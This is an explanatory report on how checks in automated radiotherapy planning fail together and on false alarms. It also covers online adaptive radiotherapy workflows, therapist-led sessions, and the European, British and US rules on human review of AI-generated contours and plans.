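Ford and colleagues' figures make it possible to test roughly whether the checks fail independently. A severe incident was visible to an average of 4.0 of the 15 checks. One check could see 63% of incidents, so the other 14 must have averaged about 24% each. If visibility to one check had nothing to do with visibility to another, the share of incidents that escaped all 15 would be at most:

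0.37 × 0.76¹⁴ ≈ 0.8%

About nine of the 292 incidents (3%) escaped, compared with about two expected if the checks were independent. The number of checks that could detect an incident also varied more than independence allows, with a standard deviation of 2.3 instead of at most 1.7. Some incidents were detectable by many checks, and others by few or none.

The 3% figure probably understates how often errors are invisible to every check, because incident reports leave out errors that nobody noticed.

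The average of 4.0 checks per incident can also understate the risk, because some errors may be detectable by only one check. Suppose each check catches two thirds of the errors it is able to detect, independently of the others. An error that four checks can detect then gets past all of them about 1% of the time, but an error that only one can detect gets through 33% of the time. Before removing a check, a hospital needs to know which errors only that check can detect.

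In *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* (Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues, 2022), ten physicists at Northwell Health went through 46 high-risk failures from the AAPM's risk assessment and decided which steps of their own process would adequately check for each. The daily contour meeting, held before planning, covered 24 of the 46 and was the only check for 14 of those. Five failures had no adequate check, including poor communication about earlier radiotherapy or a pacemaker.

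The department's own staff made these judgements, and another clinic's list would differ. But the judgements suggest that early contour review is far from redundant. If a hospital with a fully automated workflow neither holds the meeting after planning nor makes someone else responsible for checking for those 14 failures, no later step is designed to catch them.

Riegel's team also sorted two years of incident reports. The physicists' early plan review caught 7 of the 22 poor-quality plans for which it was the main check. Their later check caught 10 of 32 wrong beam settings but 14 of 16 plans for the wrong side of the body. The therapists' check came last and caught many of the errors that both physics checks had missed.

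### Why separate checkers make the same mistakes

The formula for undetected errors works only if each detection rate refers to the errors that earlier checks missed. Studies usually test each reviewer alone, so their results don't show how many errors would get past both. Suppose the contour check is removed, and tests show that the oncologist alone would catch 50% of the 300 errors and the physicist alone 60%. The physicist would then miss 120 errors. If the oncologist catches all of those, none gets through. If the oncologist misses them all too, all 120 get through. The 60 in the table assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently.

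Computer scientists tested a similar assumption in the 1980s. They had proposed running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote, believing that separately written programs would fail on different inputs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random inputs.

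Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

A program from Irvine failed on 97 inputs. A program from Virginia was right on 99.8% of all inputs, but it failed on 94 of those 97, so as a backup it could have supplied the right answer only three times.

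About half the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson thought the programs shared faults because some parts of the problem were harder than others, and the students had named much the same parts as difficult. They didn't blame the specification, which earlier use had helped to correct.

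Supporters of majority voting disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and got a similar result. The agents worked from the original specification, and 48 of their programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected.

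Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs in a million for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on fewer than one input in a million. Overlapping checks can therefore be well worth having, but multiplying their miss rates can greatly exaggerate the protection they give.

Reviewers can miss the same errors without influencing each other. Suppose half the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 90%. Each reviewer misses 50% overall. Both miss 41% of the errors, the average of 0.1² and 0.9², rather than the 25% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. A second reviewer would catch only 18% of what the first one missed, close to the 20% in the last column of the table.

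The overlap can reduce the harm from removing a check. If the contour check mostly catches obvious errors that the final reviewers would catch anyway, dropping it will lead to fewer than 60 affected patients. This assumes that the final reviewers would examine contours as carefully as they are examined in the contour check, and the Northwell list is a reason to doubt that they always would.

### Networks with the same training, reviewers with the same screen

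Contouring networks can make the same mistakes, partly because many are trained on the same public scans and some are trained on the output of other networks. In *IMPACT-Seg*, Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026) trained a network to outline 126 structures on 8,290 scans. Most of the source collections had outlines for only some of these structures, so the team filled many of the gaps with the output of existing networks, then refined and reviewed the results. If a hospital used one of those existing networks to check the new one, both might repeat a mistake that the reviewers had missed.

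Hémon and colleagues found that disagreement among five similar networks flagged most contouring failures, but not structures that the networks had missed entirely. They also caution that agreement measures consistency rather than correctness, because a method can repeat the same error.

*BAT-RM* (2026) provides a small counterexample. It compared a new network for cervical cancer with four others on 39 target contours. The new network failed on four contours, and none of the others failed on any of those four. One of the others also had four failures. If two such networks failed independently, there would be a 64% chance that their failures did not overlap, so the result is little evidence about dependence. Failure was also defined in relative terms. The new network's failures were the worst tenth of its own contours, which still had an average overlap score of 0.92 out of 1 with the reference.

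People reviewing an automated plan can miss the same error because they usually look at the same contours and the same dose histogram. If part of the target is missing from the contour, it is also missing from the histogram both reviewers see. They may also rely on each other. If the oncologist leaves the margins to the physicist and the physicist assumes the oncologist approved them, both may sign the plan without either having checked the margins.

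A reviewer's habits also make repeated checks dependent. Three of the five physicists in the margin study checked margins, which Court and colleagues say is in line with an earlier survey of the profession. If each review catches 60% of wrong margins, two independent reviews would together miss 16%. Two reviews by the same physicist would miss 40% on average, because a physicist who never checks margins would miss the error both times.

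Knight and Leveson note that hardware engineers look for shared causes of failure in backup systems and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the systems fail differently. A radiotherapy department could do the same by giving its reviewers different information. For example, one could compare the margins with the hospital's directive, while another marks the upper and lower ends of the prostate on the scan before seeing the automatic contour. This should reduce the overlap in the errors they miss, though nobody seems to have tested by how much.

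### When most alarms are false

Adding checks also adds false alarms. Let s be a check's sensitivity, c its specificity and p the share of plans with the error. Then:

share of flags that are real = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

The best physicist in the margin study had perfect sensitivity and 63% specificity. In the study, one plan in five had a wrong margin, and four of this physicist's ten flags were real. If only one plan in 100 had a wrong margin, a physicist with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right in about 2.7% of flags (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.37 × 0.99)), or one in 38.

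The 63% specificity comes from 16 correct plans, so the true value could be anywhere from about 35% to 85%. Across that range, between one in 65 and one in 16 flags would be real. For half the flags to be real, specificity would have to be about 99%.

False alarms take time, and they can also lower the detection rate. If each flag takes ten minutes to resolve, this physicist spends more than six hours for every real error. A busy colleague might check only half the flags. If the choice is random, sensitivity drops from 100% to 50%.

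False alarms become more common as checks are added, because a sound plan has to pass every check. Five independent checks with 95% specificity each would flag 23% of sound plans. A program that compares 50 items has to keep false alarms to about one in 1,000 per item to flag no more than 5% of sound plans.

A second test on the flagged plans can reduce false alarms. If a program with 95% specificity rechecked the physicist's 38 flags, only about two of the 37 false ones would remain, and roughly one remaining flag in three would be real. But the program would also dismiss some real errors, and it works best if its mistakes differ from the physicist's. A program that repeated the margin expansion in another planning system but used too tight a tolerance would raise some of the same false alarms.

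### What the formulas leave out

The formulas count all errors equally, however serious they are. The automated chart checker found errors, mostly minor, in nearly half of one clinic's plans, whereas Xia and colleagues counted serious errors and near misses in 0.1%. The value of p can therefore differ by a factor of several hundred, depending on what counts as an error and who is looking. A fuller model would weight each kind of error by the harm it does. It would also need separate detection rates for severe and minor errors, since Ford and colleagues' severe incidents were detectable by more checks than the minor ones (4.0 against 2.6).

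Errors can also interact. A target drawn 2 mm too small might be tolerable, and so might a margin entered 3 mm too small, but together they put the edge of the PTV 5 mm too far in. Conversely, a contour error that makes the target overlap an organ may spoil the dose so visibly that a reviewer catches both problems.

Detection rates also depend on how much time reviewers have. In the chart rounds that Talcott and colleagues studied, doctors caught far fewer planted errors late in the meeting. If a hospital uses faster planning to treat more patients with the same staff, its final review may catch fewer errors. In the example without a contour check, if the oncologist's detection rate falls from 50% to 25%, the number of affected patients rises from 60 to 90. If the hospital spends the saved time on longer reviews instead, the number could fall.

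Several of the inputs are missing for real workflows, including the rate of serious target errors. The Heidelberg reviewers rated two of 22 automatic targets as unacceptable, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 29%, and they may not have noticed every bad target. Nobody appears to have planted target errors in fully automated plans to see how many an oncologist's final review catches. There is also no measurement of how many errors a physicist would catch after the oncologist had missed them.

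That last number is hard to get from ordinary clinical records. At the rates in the example, a clinic that makes 500 plans a year without a contour check would have 15 serious contouring errors, and the oncologist would miss seven or eight of them. The staff would learn of those only if the physicist or someone else caught them later.

The two-round comparison that Kim, Juneja and Viscariello proposed estimates how many errors remain undetected, but the estimate is sensitive to dependence between the checks. In the earlier example, the first check found 30 errors and the second found 10 more. Those same records are consistent with five undetected errors if both checks have equal detection rates, or with 20 if the second check catches only a third of what the first one missed.

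Engineers face the same obstacle with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. Radiotherapy reviewers miss planted errors far more often than that, so researchers could measure how much their misses overlap by giving two reviewers the same faulty plans and recording which errors each one catches.

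## What happens when the whole chain must run while the patient waits on the couch?

In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff redo the contours and the plan at every session while the patient lies on the couch. Because the bladder and rectum fill differently each day, a plan fitted to that day's anatomy needs a smaller safety margin. But the team has only minutes, so it has to shorten or drop several of the usual checks. Hospitals therefore already have some experience with fewer checks, although people still correct the contours in most sessions.

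### One session, minute by minute

In *Optimizing Workflow for Cone Beam Computed Tomography-Based Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy* (2025), Kalinauskaite, Künzel and colleagues timed 613 sessions on Varian's Ethos system with 34 prostate cancer patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The median session took 24 minutes, compared with less than ten for ordinary image-guided treatment.

| Step | What happens | Who acts | Median time |
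|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up and first scan | The patient lies down and the machine takes a cone-beam CT, a 3D X-ray scan | Therapists | About 6 minutes |
| Organ review | A network outlines nearby organs and a therapist corrects them | Therapist | 3 minutes |
| Target review | Software produces the day's target from the organs and the original plan | Oncologist | 3 minutes |
| Plan selection | Software calculates two plans and staff choose one | Treatment team | 6 minutes |
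| Checks, second scan and treatment | A separate program recalculates the dose, staff scan again and approve the plan, and the beam goes on | Oncologist, physicist and therapists | 6 minutes |

The first time is simply what remains of the 24 minutes, so it is approximate.

Of the two plans, the scheduled plan keeps the original beams and shows the dose they would give to the day's anatomy, while the adaptive plan is newly optimised. Staff chose the adaptive plan in 95% of sessions. The software starts calculating while the oncologist is still reviewing the target, and has to start again if anyone edits the target.

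Careful checking has an unusual drawback here, because organs keep moving while the staff work. The odds of visible movement inside the PTV rose by about 10% with each extra minute between the two scans. If that holds for longer waits, ten more minutes would multiply the odds by about 2.6.

The Berlin team also tried to reduce the oncologist's work. When the software adjusted the target using only the bladder and rectum, the oncologist corrected the result in 61% of sessions. In a later version, therapists also corrected the prostate and seminal vesicles, and the software built the target from those outlines with fixed margins. The oncologist then had to intervene in 11% of sessions. Kalinauskaite and colleagues conclude that therapists could have handled the other 89% alone.

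But much of the correction had moved to an earlier step. Therapists changed the prostate outline in 82% of the sessions in which they reviewed it, mostly in minor ways. Organ review took 4.3 minutes instead of 2.2, target review took 2.5 instead of 5.6, and total session length did not change significantly.

### Checks that a patient on the couch rules out

Physicists cannot measure the new plan before delivery, because the patient is lying where the detector would have to go. The second dose calculation and the second scan partly replace this measurement. In Berlin, every adaptive plan passed the second calculation. That is reassuring only if the calculation would have flagged a bad plan, which the study did not test.

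Since such measurements don't detect wrong contours anyway, the time limit on contour review is a bigger concern than losing them.

Hospitals can still test the system between patients. *Development of a phantom‐based end‐to‐end QA workflow for online adaptive radiotherapy* (Niedling, Schindhelm and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at University Hospital Würzburg. Staff put a 3D-printed section of a male pelvis into a phantom, a block that absorbs radiation much as the body does. The original plan came from a digitally altered scan in which the prostate was 10 mm from its position in the phantom, so the system had to adapt. Staff then swapped the printed pelvis for a detector and delivered the new plan.

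The test clearly detected a 3% change in radiation output, a 3 mm shift of the phantom and a wrong scanner setting. It passed plans with a 1% output change or a beam angle off by 1°, but those errors changed the target dose by at most 1.2%.

The Ethos network could not outline the phantom reliably, so staff drew the contours by hand. The test therefore covers imaging, planning and delivery, but not automatic contouring. According to Niedling and colleagues, Chapman and colleagues had earlier tested contouring on deformed phantom images but did not measure the dose.

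### What risk analyses predict

Balaji, Wegener and colleagues (2026), in *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy*, reviewed eleven published risk analyses. Together, the analyses listed 300 ways a session or its preparation could go wrong, 49.6% of them high-risk. Human and process errors accounted for 144 entries and contouring for 124, though some entries were in more than one group.

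Most high-risk failures arose during the session, especially in imaging, recontouring and replanning. For example, staff might outline an organ badly because they were in a hurry, overlook a broken dose limit, or deliver the old plan instead of the new one. Preparing the original plan, usually called the reference plan, was the next most important source of risk.

In their review, Balaji and colleagues describe a "domino effect" in which an early error spoils the later steps. On one type of machine, the Elekta Unity, a wrong tissue density in the reference plan carries over into every session and is hard to notice. On older versions of Ethos, users cannot inspect the image matching that the dose calculation depends on. The review does not estimate how often errors spread in these ways. When a study did not report the consequences of a failure, the reviewers inferred them from their own clinical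 experience.

The 49.6% figure summarises expert opinion. The risk classes combine how often a failure might occur with how severe it would be, but leave out how easily staff would notice it. Two of the eleven studies gave no scores, so one reviewer supplied them and another checked them. Centres with little experience of adaptation also tended to rate more failures as high-risk.

Reports of actual incidents are scarce. Balaji's team found no relevant reports in SAFRON, the IAEA's incident database, and two in RO-ILS, its American counterpart. The risk analyses had already covered the problems in both reports. Two reports are far too few to show how often adaptive sessions go wrong.

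*Adaptive radiotherapy incident-informed team training* describes local incidents, including one in a session for pancreatic cancer. Somebody drew part of the tumour outside the ring where staff were supposed to contour, and nobody noticed until a scan midway through treatment. A reconstruction showed that part of the liver would have received the full 10 Gy if the session had continued.

In another session, the second scan showed that the stomach had moved into the high-dose region while the team was planning. Staff waited five minutes, scanned again, saw no improvement and cancelled the treatment. According to the reconstruction, the small bowel would have received about 10 Gy, above the limit of 6.6 Gy per session. Reviewing the plan alone could not have revealed this overdose.

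### A year in Würzburg

*Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) compared the Würzburg team's predictions with what happened. Before the first adaptive treatments in 2022, the team listed 122 possible failures. Over the next year, staff recorded 66 irregularities in 400 adaptive sessions, about one for every six. Routine checks caught most of them.

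The most common problem, recorded 24 times, was an automatic target that fitted worse than a simple copy of the original outline. Extreme changes in bladder or rectum filling came up nine times, and staff skipped the second scan three times. Some problems had not been on the list, including a target that grew too long for the treatment field during the session and a few unintended clicks that stopped certain structures from updating with the day's contours.

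Eight staff members then rescored the risks, and the team looked for remedies for the 20 highest. These are some examples:

| Risk | Risk number | Proposed remedy | Expected risk number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor adapting the plan doesn't know the patient's details | 102.4 | Team review of contours | 64.7 |
| Quality checks are too loose to detect a wrong plan | 73.5 | Different dose-checking software | 48.0 |
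| No template exists, so staff enter planning values on the spot | 61.6 | Templates prepared in advance | 30.8 |
| Staff leave out a patient's individual dose goals | 43.7 | Automated plan check | 21.3 |

The expected numbers are estimates made before anyone had tested the remedies. The top risk arises when the usual doctor is away and a substitute knows the machine but not the patient. Several other high-ranking risks involve planning templates, and a mistake in a template can affect every session. The team did not score any remedy for a wrong or outdated template, a risk that scored 68.1.

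Some remedies make an error harmless, so nobody has to catch it. *Bringing online adaptive radiotherapy to a standard C-arm linac* (Groot Koerkamp, Bol and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at UMC Utrecht in which staff could have selected the reference plan by mistake. The team gave that plan a couch angle that triggers a warning and set its output to one monitor unit, compared with a median of 1,086 for the adaptive plans. Even if staff overrode every warning, the patient would receive almost no radiation.

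The Utrecht team adapted 33 of 35 sessions for three bladder cancer patients. Software failures interrupted the other two, and staff used a separate back-up plan with wider margins in some directions.

*Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy* (Wilke, Christ and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow in Zurich in which scripts add margins, and a physicist and a physician discuss any case where the PTV has changed in size by more than 20%. The scripts should prevent many slips during a session. But if the reference plan has the wrong margin and the script repeats it every day, the PTV will not change much in size and the comparison will miss the error.

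### Who is in the room

At Würzburg, an oncologist, a physicist and therapists attend every adaptive session. Other hospitals call the oncologist in less often. *Leveraging CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for dose escalation in hypofractionated radiotherapy* describes a lung cancer programme in which an oncologist leads the first session and at least one a week. Physicists lead the rest with a trained doctor on site, and staff check the contours and plan again later that day. Only an oncologist may redraw the target.

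Amsterdam UMC has gone further with bladder cancer by having two trained therapists run the sessions. *Clinical implementation of RTT-only CBCT-guided online adaptive focal radiotherapy for bladder cancer* (Goudschaal, Azzarouali and colleagues, 2024) describes 14 patients treated this way. An oncologist and a physicist attended each patient's first session and were on call afterwards. The therapists had practised on a simulator, passed an assessment and completed ten supervised clinical sessions.

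They ran 220 of the 280 sessions without help. After the first 14 sessions, they called for help in 46 of the remaining 266 (17%). They asked the physicist mainly about differences in beam output between the new plan and the original, and the oncologist mainly about the small bowel. They corrected the bladder outline in nearly every session and the tumour outline in 44%.

An oncologist later graded 84 of the tumour outlines and agreed with 51, but would have changed 22 by less than 3 mm and 11 by 3 to 6 mm. Goudschaal and colleagues count all 84 as acceptable because the tumour should still have been inside the PTV. That standard is generous, since the PTV also has to allow for movement. The oncologist graded finished outlines instead of drawing new ones, which may have increased the agreement. Varian funded the study.

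Sessions averaged 24.1 minutes when therapists led them, down from 27.6 minutes in the earlier training year, when the full team attended. Practice may explain some of the difference. In *Treatment time and learning curve analysis of 1.5 T MR-Linac workflows*, therapist-led adaptation was three minutes faster for prostate cancer but not significantly faster for the other tumours studied.

The best evidence on patient outcomes comes from Toronto. Moreira, Rosewall and colleagues (2026), in *Transition from Oncologist- to Therapist-Led MRI-Guided Ultra-Hypofractionated Adaptive Prostate Radiation Therapy*, compared 78 patients who had oncologist-led adaptation with 88 later patients who had therapist-led adaptation. Across 1,158 daily plans, average doses to the target, bladder and urethra differed by less than 1%. After three years, 93.5% of the oncologist-led group and 95.0% of the therapist-led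 group were alive with no PSA rise indicating recurrence.

During treatment, 27% of the therapist-led group had moderate or worse urinary side effects, compared with 9% of the other group. But 43% of the therapist-led group already had such symptoms before treatment, compared with 17% of the other group. After statistical adjustment, only earlier symptoms were clearly linked to the side effects, though the difference between the groups remained close to significance (p = 0.059). The groups also received different doses, and the study was not randomised.

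The similar doses are weaker evidence than the similar outcomes. Moreira's team took the doses from plans based on each day's contours, so a badly drawn target could still appear well covered. Williams, Mohajer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of therapeutic radiographer target volume contouring*, avoided this problem at the Royal Marsden in London by making bladder plans on therapists' outlines and measuring coverage on a reference target. They found the coverage acceptable.

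### What happens when nobody edits the contours

In therapist-led sessions, a person still checks the contours. Azzarouali, Goudschaal and colleagues tested what would happen without that check by rerunning 340 bladder cancer sessions in a simulator without any edits (*Minimizing human interference in an online fully automated daily adaptive radiotherapy workflow*, 2024). They measured the dose from the resulting plans on the contours that staff had corrected and used in treatment.

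In the real sessions, staff had corrected the bladder 91% of the time and the tumour 68%. They had accepted every contour unchanged in only 4% of sessions. The simulated plans had to give at least 95% of the prescribed dose to at least 98% of each target:

| Target | How the software produced it | Sessions that met the requirement without edits |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bladder and pelvic lymph nodes | Mainly a network outline of the bladder on the day's scan | 95% |
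| Boost to the tumour area | The original tumour outline, deformed to fit the day's anatomy, plus a margin | 65% |

These results reasonably support less editing when the whole bladder is the target, but skipping the edits would be unsafe for the boost. The automatic outline of the boost target had a median of 78% of the corrected volume, and in the worst sessions only about 70% of the target received enough dose. The software did worst when the bladder had changed a lot since the planning scan. The boost requirement failed in 17% of sessions where the bladder volume differed by less than 50 cubic centimetres, and in 54% of those where it differed by more than 150.

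The corrected contours may also contain errors. Staff started from the software's outlines and may have left some of its mistakes in place, in which case the simulation would understate the harm from skipping edits. But editing took about five minutes, and Azzarouali and colleagues estimate that bladder filling in that time can require up to 3 mm of extra margin, so a small correction could do more harm than good.

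Results for other cancers also depend on the target. *Review of cone beam computed tomography based online adaptive radiotherapy* describes a study of 25 prostate cancer patients in which most plans met their goals without edits, though a physician still had to check for outliers. In 290 lung cancer sessions, replanning on unedited contours improved target coverage, and editing improved it further. *Prospects for daily online adaptive radiotherapy for cervical cancer* covers 265 sessions, 140 of them with patients who still had a uterus. On average, the centre of the automatic uterus outline was 17 mm from the centre of the edited one.

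### Does a daily plan need less checking than the first one?

An error in one adaptive session usually affects only that session, and the team can also use the scheduled plan or cancel treatment for the day, as it did for the patient with pancreatic cancer. But a single error matters more in a short course. That patient was prescribed 50 Gy in five sessions, so each session delivered a fifth of the dose.

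Redrawing the target every day can reduce the effect of contour errors, because independent errors average out, as daily shifts on the couch do. But the software may misread the same anatomy every time, and those errors don't average out. In Amsterdam, all the simulated sessions that failed the whole-bladder requirement came from two of the 17 patients, one of whom had a pouch in the bladder wall. If contour errors had a standard deviation of 2 mm and were all independent, their average over 20 sessions would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 mm. If half the variance came from features of the patient that don't change, that figure would be about 1.4 mm.

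Repetition also gives the team more chances to make a mistake. If each session has an independent 1% chance of a serious error, 18% of patients will have at least one in a course of 20 sessions. The average share of treatment affected is still 1%, but more patients are exposed to some error.

Time pressure probably makes errors harder to catch. A hazard analysis described in *Commissioning a standalone adaptive radiotherapy linac in a multi‐vendor environment* predicted that the most common sources of error would be omitted steps, rushing and inadequate training. None of these clinical studies planted errors to measure how many a team catches with a patient waiting.

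The scheduled plan does not protect against mistakes in the reference plan, because it has the same prescription and both daily plans use the same stored margins. Daily replanning therefore repeats a wrong entry. The scheduled plan can also be a poor substitute when the adaptive plan fails, because a hospital that expects to adapt every day may have chosen narrower margins. *Clinical Practice-Based Failure Modes and Root Cause Analysis* lists inadequate fallback plans among the problems that occurred across more than 1,000 pelvic sessions.

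The experience with adaptation therefore supports training other staff to review contours, at least for selected patients and with help on call. It is much weaker evidence on whether contour review can be dropped from the initial plan. Doctors in Amsterdam had outlined the tumour on the planning scan before the first session, and the software adjusted that outline each day. A fully automated initial plan has no earlier human outline, and an error in its target can affect the whole course of treatment.

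During an adaptive session, a quick review also helps keep the plan accurate, because the organs have less time to move. Staff review an initial plan without the patient on the couch, except in all-in-one first treatments, so ten more minutes spent on the contours take up staff time but don't make the plan less accurate.

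## What do law and professional guidance require of the people involved?

European and British law makes a clinician responsible for every course of radiotherapy and requires a physicist's close involvement. Neither specifies when or how thoroughly anyone must check a contour. The most specific requirements for review are conditions of use for individual products. Professional bodies publish the most detailed lists of checks, but only as advice.

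### European radiation protection law

The main EU text is the European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013). A directive binds the member states, which write it into national law and may add stricter rules. This one has three requirements that bear directly on automated planning:

- A practitioner, normally the oncologist in radiotherapy, takes clinical responsibility for every medical exposure, the legal term for any use of radiation on a patient.
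- Each patient's target exposure needs individual planning and appropriate verification, with the dose to other tissue as low as reasonably achievable for the purpose of the treatment.
- A medical physics expert is "closely involved" in radiotherapy.

The expert has to be human, because the directive defines the expert as an individual or, where national law allows it, a group of individuals with officially recognised competence (reproduced in Torresin, 2019).

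The directive's requirement for individual planning doesn't rule out automation. The Heidelberg script made a new plan from each man's scan, which is individual planning in any ordinary sense, and the directive doesn't specify who or what draws the contours. "Closely involved" is also open to interpretation. A physicist who tests the workflow and reviews every plan clearly qualifies. One who tests it but reviews only a sample might qualify, though an inspector could reasonably disagree.

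The directive also requires each radiotherapy department's quality assurance to include a study of the risk of accidental exposures. A hospital that removes a checkpoint would presumably have to redo any study that assumed the checkpoint was there.

### The British regulations

In Great Britain, *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* put most of these rules into effect. They divide duties among a referrer, a practitioner, operators and the employer, usually the hospital or its parent organisation. Nobody may irradiate a patient until a practitioner has justified the exposure, which means deciding that its benefits outweigh its harms. The practitioner must also ensure that target exposures are individually planned. Operators carry out the practical tasks, and each is responsible for those they perform.

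The government's non-binding *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* counts treatment planning as one of these tasks. When a program does all the planning, the operator is presumably whoever runs it or checks its output, though the guidance doesn't discuss this case.

Someone must also authorise each exposure, often with a signature. According to the guidance, authorisation shows that justification took place. It therefore records the decision to irradiate but doesn't show that anybody looked at the contours.

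Any duty to approve contours comes from the employer's written procedures, which staff must follow by law. One hospital can therefore require contour approval while another does not. An employer can also remove the requirement by rewriting its procedures, as long as it still meets its other duties.

Amendments in 2024 brought software within the definition of equipment. Hospitals must now record which software version they use and when they installed it. They must also test equipment before its first use, at regular intervals, and after maintenance that could affect its performance. These requirements help protect against a new version of a contouring network that fails where the old one worked, provided that hospitals treat an update as maintenance.

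Under the same guidance, software may support "clinical evaluation" but "cannot be used autonomously". Clinical evaluation means interpreting the information from an exposure, as a radiologist does when reading a scan. Outlining a tumour on a planning CT arguably counts too, though only a court could settle this. If it does count, treating a patient on unreviewed contours would go against the guidance.

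### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act will add rules about the software itself. *Article 14* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly requires that human oversight be possible, in proportion to the system's risk and autonomy. A workflow that runs unattended for nine minutes and then waits for an oncologist could probably comply. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 has no such rule for radiotherapy targets.

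These requirements don't apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It isn't obvious which public hospitals this deadline covers. Hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

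The rules may change again before 2028. The Act's requirements are currently set to apply directly to medical devices, according to Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices in Europe. A separate Commission proposal would move devices to the part of the Act's annex where the requirements do not apply directly, so Article 14 may never apply directly to planning software. The German Medical Association (2026) opposes the move on grounds of patient safety but, if it goes ahead, wants the requirements for high-risk AI written into the law on medical devices instead. A progress report by the Council of the European Union expected the European Parliament to vote in early 2027.

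### What the FDA has cleared

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may market planning software. Such products usually take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Radiation Planning Assistant was compared with Varian's Eclipse.

The clearance from the FDA (2023) covers head and neck, cervical and breast cancers, and brain metastases. Users must import every automatic contour and plan into their own planning system "for review, edit, and final dose calculation". The clearance doesn't cover prostate cancer, so it didn't apply to the prostate plans in ARCHERY and the margin study, which were both research.

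The clearance covers both of the Assistant's workflows, the one that stops for contour edits before arc planning and the one that finishes a simpler plan first. In the second workflow, a user who then edits the contours in the Assistant has to delete the plan. The Assistant is therefore already cleared to plan simple treatments from start to finish, provided someone reviews the result. The newer prototype makes cervical arc plans without stopping, which doesn't match the cleared process, so MD Anderson would probably need a new clearance to market it.

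The tests behind the clearance also assumed that people would correct the contours. For cervical and head and neck targets, the main measure was recall, the share of the doctor's target that the automatic one covered. The 25th percentile of recall had to be at least 0.7, so software could pass even if almost a quarter of its targets each missed more than 30% of the doctor's target. The summary says that the Assistant passed but not by how much. It also says that low recall could lead to a plan that misses the target, and that users are expected to review and edit the contours. A hospital therefore can't cite this clearance as evidence that the contours are safe without review.

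Other clearances leave more room for interpretation. Innolitics, which republishes FDA records, lists a contouring product indicated for treatment planners to "assist in contouring and reviewing anatomical structures". This wording makes clear that a person is meant to be involved, but not how closely they have to check the contours. Another Innolitics record covers RT Elements 4.5, which includes AI that outlines tumours, so cleared software isn't limited to healthy organs. In April 2025 the FDA also cleared Oncospace, a planning product in the same regulatory class as the Assistant (FDA, 2025). No cleared product appears to permit treatment without a clinician's review.

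These conditions bind manufacturers more than doctors, because the FDA generally doesn't regulate how doctors practise. A clinic that skipped the Assistant's required review wouldn't necessarily break federal device law, but it would have a hard time defending itself if a harmed patient sued. States license doctors and regulate most treatment machines, and their rules differ.

### Advice from professional bodies

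The AAPM's guidance covers plan review in far more detail than these laws. Practice guideline 11.a, by Xia and colleagues, uses "must" for steps required to conform to the guideline and "should" for prudent practice that allows occasional exceptions. Even the "must" steps are advice unless a state or an accrediting body adopts them. Task Group 275's report ranks possible failures by risk and recommends checks for them. Both documents cover ordinary planning, and neither specifies which checks a fully automated workflow can omit.

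A joint guideline from ESTRO and the AAPM (Hurkmans et al., 2024) directly addresses AI, including its use in contouring and planning. It mainly covers how to develop, validate and report on models. This can help a hospital judge the evidence for a product, but it doesn't settle who has to approve a plan.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations* gives British departments sample protocols, a sample risk assessment and sample entitlement matrices, which are tables of the tasks each member of staff may perform. A hospital that wants to drop a checkpoint could use such a table to see whether anyone had taken over each of the old checks.

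After an accident, courts and investigators often use even advisory professional guidelines as evidence of what a careful department would have done, so a hospital that departs from them should be able to explain why.

### Who answers for an error that passed review?

Suppose that a user enters a 3 mm margin instead of 6 mm, an oncologist and a physicist approve the plan, and the patient receives too little dose. Under the British regulations, several parties could be responsible:

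| Party | Relevant duty | What an investigator would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Written procedures, trained staff, tested software, a study of risks | Whether anyone had the job of comparing margins with the directive |
| Practitioner | Individual planning of the target exposure | Whether the oncologist approved the margin or only the finished plan |
| Operators | The tasks each of them carried out | Who entered the margin, who checked it, and whether they followed the procedure |
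| Medical physics expert | Close involvement, including in testing and training | Whether anyone knew that reviewers tend to miss wrong margins |

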